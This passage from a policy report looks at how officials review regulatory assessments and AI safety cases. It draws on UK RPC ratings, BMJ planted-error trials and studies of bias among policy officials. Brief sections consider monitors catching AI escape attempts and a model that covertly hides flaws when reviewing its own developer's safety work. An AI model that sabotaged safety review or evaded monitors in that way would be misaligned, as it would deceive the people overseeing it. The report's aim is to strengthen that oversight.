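None of these samples is random, because researchers can study only the rules for which someone later measured the costs. The after-the-fact figures can also be wrong, since they may miss companies that closed or products that nobody launched, and they often depend on data from the regulated companies. It is therefore more useful for an official to ask which cause of error applies to an industry estimate than to cut every estimate by a fixed percentage. For example, AI companies may well find cheaper ways to comply, because the cost of running a given test tends to fall as tools improve.

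### The UK Regulatory Policy Committee

Britain's Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC), set up in 2009, is a permanent body that critiques cost-benefit studies it didn't write. Its members are part-time outside experts, supported by a secretariat of civil servants. When a government department proposes a rule, it sends the RPC an assessment of the problem, the options and their likely effects. The RPC rates the assessment green if it is fit for purpose and red if it isn't. It judges the quality of the analysis and leaves the merits of the policy to ministers.

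If a department's first version of an assessment is poor, the RPC can send an "Initial Review Notice" that explains the faults and lets the department revise it before the final rating. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *How the quality of regulatory assessments compares across departments* (2026) covers 122 assessments since 2023. The RPC rated 70% of them green on first submission and sent notices for 28%. The other 2% went straight to red because the department had already published the assessment. Six assessments were red at the end, so about nine in ten of the assessments that received a notice improved enough to pass. Half of the Home Office's first submissions were unfit, compared with one in seven from the Department for Transport.

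An assessment can get a green rating from the RPC even if its estimate of costs is poor. The RPC separately grades the "regulatory scorecard", where a department sets out the expected effects of a rule, on a scale from Good to Very Weak. These grades don't count toward the green or red rating. One in five scorecards was Weak or Very Weak, which means that it gave inadequate support for a decision.

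The high pass rate after revision shows that departments rewrite their documents, but it is much weaker evidence that ministers change their decisions. According to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *Red rated RPC opinions (since May 2015)*, a red opinion informs ministers' decision on whether to proceed, but they may proceed anyway. In February 2026, the committee gave a red rating to the assessments for new energy standards for buildings, which the government planned to introduce through regulations that year. The next day, the committee did the same for a new standard for rented homes.

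Sometimes the review comes too late to affect the legislation. Parliament passed an emergency law on the steel industry in a single day in April 2025. The department submitted its assessment late, and the Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC) did not send its opinion until 8 December, according to the RPC's *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Bill* (2025). The RPC is faster under normal conditions, and in 2026 it took about nine weeks to review the assessment for a financial services bill.

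The RPC was still operating in late November 2026, with the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade as its sponsor. If ministers introduce the AI bill that MPs have asked for, that department would probably write the assessment, and the RPC would have to criticise its sponsor's work. The RPC's economists could question the baseline and the number of companies covered, but they would need help from AI specialists to judge how much testing a frontier model would cost or how much harm it would prevent.

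British departments are also legally required to review many rules after they take effect, which could show whether the original forecasts were right. The Regulatory Policy Committee (2026) complained in a post on 24 November that departments are still failing to meet this requirement. Without those reviews, nobody can tell whether assessments the RPC rated green predicted costs any better than those it rated red.

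## Experiments on finding planted errors and on training reviewers

The RPC can't know how many mistakes it missed in the assessments it rated green, because it doesn't know how many there were. Medical journals have avoided this problem by planting errors in a paper, sending it to reviewers and counting how many errors the reviewers find. Other experiments have measured how well officials interpret evidence. No published trial appears to have tested officials on an AI safety case, so these experiments are the closest substitutes.

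### Two errors out of eight

Godlee et al. (1998) inserted eight errors into a paper that the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, was about to publish, and sent it to 420 potential reviewers. The 221 who replied noticed two errors on average. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none. Neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor making reviewers sign their reports affected the number of errors they found.

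In a larger *BMJ* trial, about 600 reviewers received three papers over several months, each containing nine major errors and five minor ones. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports that reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors (29%) in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. They most often caught biased randomisation, a flaw in how researchers assign patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper had spotted it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't. Reviewers were especially likely to miss errors about the context of a study.

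The reviewers were unpaid volunteers who knew the papers were part of an experiment, and some may have stopped looking once they found enough errors to justify rejection. Stopping there is reasonable for a journal reviewer, but an official who stops at the first fatal flaw in a safety case may get back a version with only that flaw fixed.

More reviewers would help, but less than their average detection rate suggests. If each finds 29% of the errors, independently of the others, and all errors are equally hard to find, seven reviewers together would find about 90%. But if only one reviewer in twenty would notice a particular error, seven would catch it about 30% of the time. If an office adds people with the same background, they will mostly raise the same obvious objections.

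A document's conclusion also affects how closely reviewers check it. Emerson, Warme and colleagues sent 210 reviewers one of two versions of a paper that differed only in whether the treatment had worked. Reviewers found more errors in the version that reported no difference, according to the European Association of Science Editors' summary, *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010). They also scored the positive version's methods higher, although the methods were identical. An official who hopes a model is safe might read a reassuring safety case just as leniently.

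### A day of training

The larger *BMJ* trial also tested whether training helps, and *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) reports the results. After the first paper, one group of reviewers attended a one-day workshop on what editors want and how to appraise a randomised trial. Another group received similar material to study at home, and the third got no training. Reviewers received the second paper two or three months later and the third about six months after that.

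| | Home study | Workshop | No training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major errors found in the second paper, out of nine | 3.14 | 2.96 | 2.13 |
| Major errors found in the third paper, out of nine | 3.37 | 3.18 | 2.71 |
| Reviewers who recommended rejecting the second paper | 92% | 84% | 76% |

Training helped reviewers find about one more error in the second paper, but they still missed about two thirds of the errors. By the third paper, the gap between trained and untrained reviewers had narrowed, partly because the untrained group had improved, and it was no longer statistically significant after adjustment. More than 80% of the people who took either course expected to write better reviews. A government will therefore learn little about whether a course works by asking participants if they found it useful.

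Trained reviewers also rejected more papers, and the home-study group was still doing so at the third paper. Every test paper deserved rejection, so Schroter and colleagues could not tell whether training had made reviewers more discerning or only harsher. An official who objects to everything would find every planted error but would not help a minister tell sound safety cases from flawed ones.

Other short courses have done no better. *Effect of attendance at a training session on peer reviewer quality* found that a four-hour workshop for experienced reviewers had no detectable effect. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a meta-analysis, pooled four randomised trials with 616 reviewers and found no improvement in the quality of their reports. In one of these trials, *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?* (Houry, Green and Callaham, 2012),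 each new reviewer discussed their first three reviews with a senior colleague. The pooled estimate is imprecise and the trials' results differed, so a modest benefit is still possible.

Schroter and colleagues cite earlier research in which reviewers with extended training in epidemiology and statistics wrote better reviews. People who choose such training may be better critics to begin with, but the finding is a reason to hire people who already have those skills rather than send generalists on a course. The NRC does something similar when it trains experienced inspectors as risk analysts. British regulators have written guides to the common faults of safety cases, but none appears to have published a test of whether staff find more faults after reading them. There also appears to be no published test of whether courses on AI evaluation help officials find more faults.

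### Officials misreading a small table

Banuri, Dercon and Gauri tested 2,878 staff of the World Bank and Britain's Department for International Development (DfID), the ministry that then ran foreign aid. The experiment, described by Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019), in *Biased Policy Professionals*, used a table like this one, without the last column:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share that got better |
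|---|---|---|---|
| Used the skin cream | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 | 84% |

The cream did harm, but a reader who only notices that 223 is the largest number will conclude that it worked. Some participants saw the table with these labels or with the outcomes swapped, and 65% read it correctly. Others saw the same four numbers as evidence on whether a higher minimum wage raised or lowered the incomes of the poor. Only 45% of them read it correctly, which is worse than guessing.

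Participants also said whether they wanted incomes to be more equal or thought larger differences were needed as an incentive. Those with the most extreme views were six or seven percentage points less likely than neutral colleagues to read the wage table correctly when it contradicted their views. These views had no such effect on their answers to the skin cream question.

This bias explains little of the 20-point gap between the two questions. People with neutral views also did worse on the wage question, and the bias helps readers whose views match the data as well as hurting those whose views don't. The wage question may have been harder because it described a more complicated situation, with local governments in place of patients. Readers of safety cases could have the same difficulty, since the same simple comparison may come after forty pages of technical description. For example,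 if a monitor caught 223 of 298 escape attempts with a new filter and 107 of 128 without it, the filter lowered the catch rate from 84% to 75%.

Wording affected people's choices more than ideology did. Banuri and colleagues asked participants to choose between two treatments for a disease expected to infect 12,000 people. One would save 4,000 people for certain, while the other had a one in three chance of saving everyone and would otherwise save nobody. When the question described the outcomes as lives saved, 22% chose the gamble, compared with 65% when it described the same outcomes as deaths. A developer makes a similar choice of wording when it writes that a monitor "stops 98% of attempts" instead of "misses one in 50".

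In a follow-up, DfID economists answered both kinds of question alone in the morning and in pairs that afternoon. The 39 pairs read the table correctly 12% more often, though some of the gain may have come from seeing the question twice. Discussion did not reduce the effect of describing outcomes as deaths. Banuri and colleagues suggest that discussion helps when everyone can recognise the right answer once somebody points it out. This probably applies to the mistake in the estimate of 1 in 10,000, where the developer tested the monitor only inside a working sandbox, but it doesn't apply to judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

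### How far good news moves people

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, studied 400 people at development bank workshops and headquarters and by video call. About a fifth were government policymakers, and the rest were researchers or staff of aid agencies. Participants estimated how much a programme would raise school enrolment, saw invented results from new studies and then gave a new estimate. The weight *k* they put on the new results comes from

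new estimate = old estimate + *k* × (study result − old estimate).

Someone who expected a gain of 3 percentage points, saw a result of 5 and revised their estimate to 4 has a *k* of 0.5. In one analysis, *k* was 0.17 higher when results were better than expected than when they were worse by the same amount. With a 2-point gap between expectation and result, a person would therefore move about a third of a point further after good news than after bad. In a narrower analysis that excluded more of the odd answers, the difference was only 0.08 and could have been due to chance.

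Participants also paid too little attention to confidence intervals, though this finding is even noisier. Vivalt and Coville simulated the effect of both biases over six studies. A typical participant would come to believe in a gain of 4.5 points when the evidence supported 4.1, and their range of plausible values would be 31% too narrow. Overconfidence is therefore the larger problem in the simulation, as it was in the reactor study that Lewis and colleagues criticised.

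The policymakers began with higher expectations than the researchers and were more certain of them, despite knowing less about the programmes. Vivalt and Coville found no significant difference between the groups in how they handled new evidence, but with only about 84 policymakers, a small difference could have gone undetected. The participants may also have wanted these programmes to succeed, while officials reading about AI risk may have different hopes.

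People responded more sensibly to an estimate's precision when they saw the sample size than when they saw the equivalent confidence interval. An official could therefore ask a developer to write the test results, such as "no misses in 30 tests", beside any claimed failure rate.

### Two decision aids

Officials may also respond too weakly to the size of a number. Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers’ Sensitivity to Program Impact*, showed American federal employees six hypothetical programmes and asked for the highest cost at which they would fund each. The descriptions varied how many people a programme reached, how long its effects lasted, and whether it affected the final outcome or only a step towards it. The study had 192 participants from 22 agencies, according to the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond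 to program impact*.

Toma and Bell measured the elasticity of officials' valuations, roughly the percentage by which a valuation rises when a programme's impact rises by 1%. It was 0.33, so doubling the impact raised officials' valuations by only about 26%. Among 500 members of the public, the elasticity was 0.21, so doubling the impact raised valuations by 16%.

Two simple aids made officials' valuations more sensitive to a programme's impact. Showing two similar programmes side by side raised the elasticity by 0.26, so doubling the impact then raised the valuation by about 51%. A calculator that converted total cost into yearly cost per person raised the elasticity by 0.20. An elasticity below 1 isn't necessarily a mistake, since officials may have good reasons to value a programme beyond the number of people it reaches. But the calculator added no new information, so difficult arithmetic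 must have been part of the problem.

Some kinds of experience may also help. Toma and Bell found that officials with more practice at this type of decision responded more to impact. According to the World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?*, self-reported experience with evaluation made no such difference.

Officials could easily adapt both aids, by putting two developers' estimates for the same danger side by side or by converting a rate into a yearly count. A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 runs sounds small, but over two million runs a year it means 200 failures. Neither aid can detect a false input. If the true rate is 1 in 400, the calculator will still show 200 failures instead of 5,000.

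Toma and Bell also cite research in which policymakers cared more about whether a result would apply in their own setting than about whether the study was sound. Journal reviewers in the *BMJ* trial had nearly the opposite weakness. They caught biased randomisation but missed errors of context. A team of policymakers and journal reviewers might find more problems than either group alone, but none of these experiments tested such a team.

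### AI systems as reviewers

An AI system can check every sum in a long safety case within minutes, compare the text with the developer's earlier reports, and read the cited papers. It can also suggest defeaters for an official to consider. But it can't see test records that the developer left out, and it can't tell from the text any better than a human reader can how often a monitor really fails.

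No published test appears to have measured how many planted errors an AI system finds in a frontier developer's safety case. An office should run such a test before relying on an AI system for review, and should also count the false alarms. If a tool makes 40 objections and four are right, an official who needs half an hour to check each one will spend 18 hours on false alarms.

The benefit also depends on how much the tool's findings overlap with the official's. If the tool catches 60% of the errors and an official catches 29%, together they would catch 72% if their misses were independent, but 60% if the official found only errors that the tool also found.

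Using the reviewed company's own model, as Anthropic did when Claude reviewed its August risk report, creates a further problem, because a model that covertly undermined safety work might hide the most important flaws. Even a model with no hidden goals may have picked up its developer's assumptions in training. An office could use a different company's model, though that model may have learned from much of the same text and miss some of the same flaws. The office would also need to run that model on computers it controls to avoid handing one developer's confidential documents to another.

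Officials could use a version of Emerson's experiment to test whether the tool favours its maker. They would give it two copies of a safety case with the same planted errors, changing only the names of the developer and its model. If the tool consistently found fewer errors in the copy with its maker's name, they would know not to use it to review that company's safety cases.

### A trial with safety cases

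A planted-error trial on safety cases would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could insert nine faults into a complete safety case, such as a 2% miss rate supported by only 30 tests, a missing route to harm, or a citation that contradicts the claim. Some officials would get an unaltered copy, so that the researchers could count false alarms. Others could get the argument as a diagram instead of text, or take a short course on finding defeaters. Safety engineers disagree about whether such methods help. Barrett and colleagues concluded that theirs did, but they had no comparison group.

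If officials' scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 errors, two groups of 36 would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one error. That is 72 people, and the AI Office's safety unit has just over 40. Several governments would have to pool their staff, or one government would have to include officials from older safety regulators who have read safety cases for years but know little about AI.
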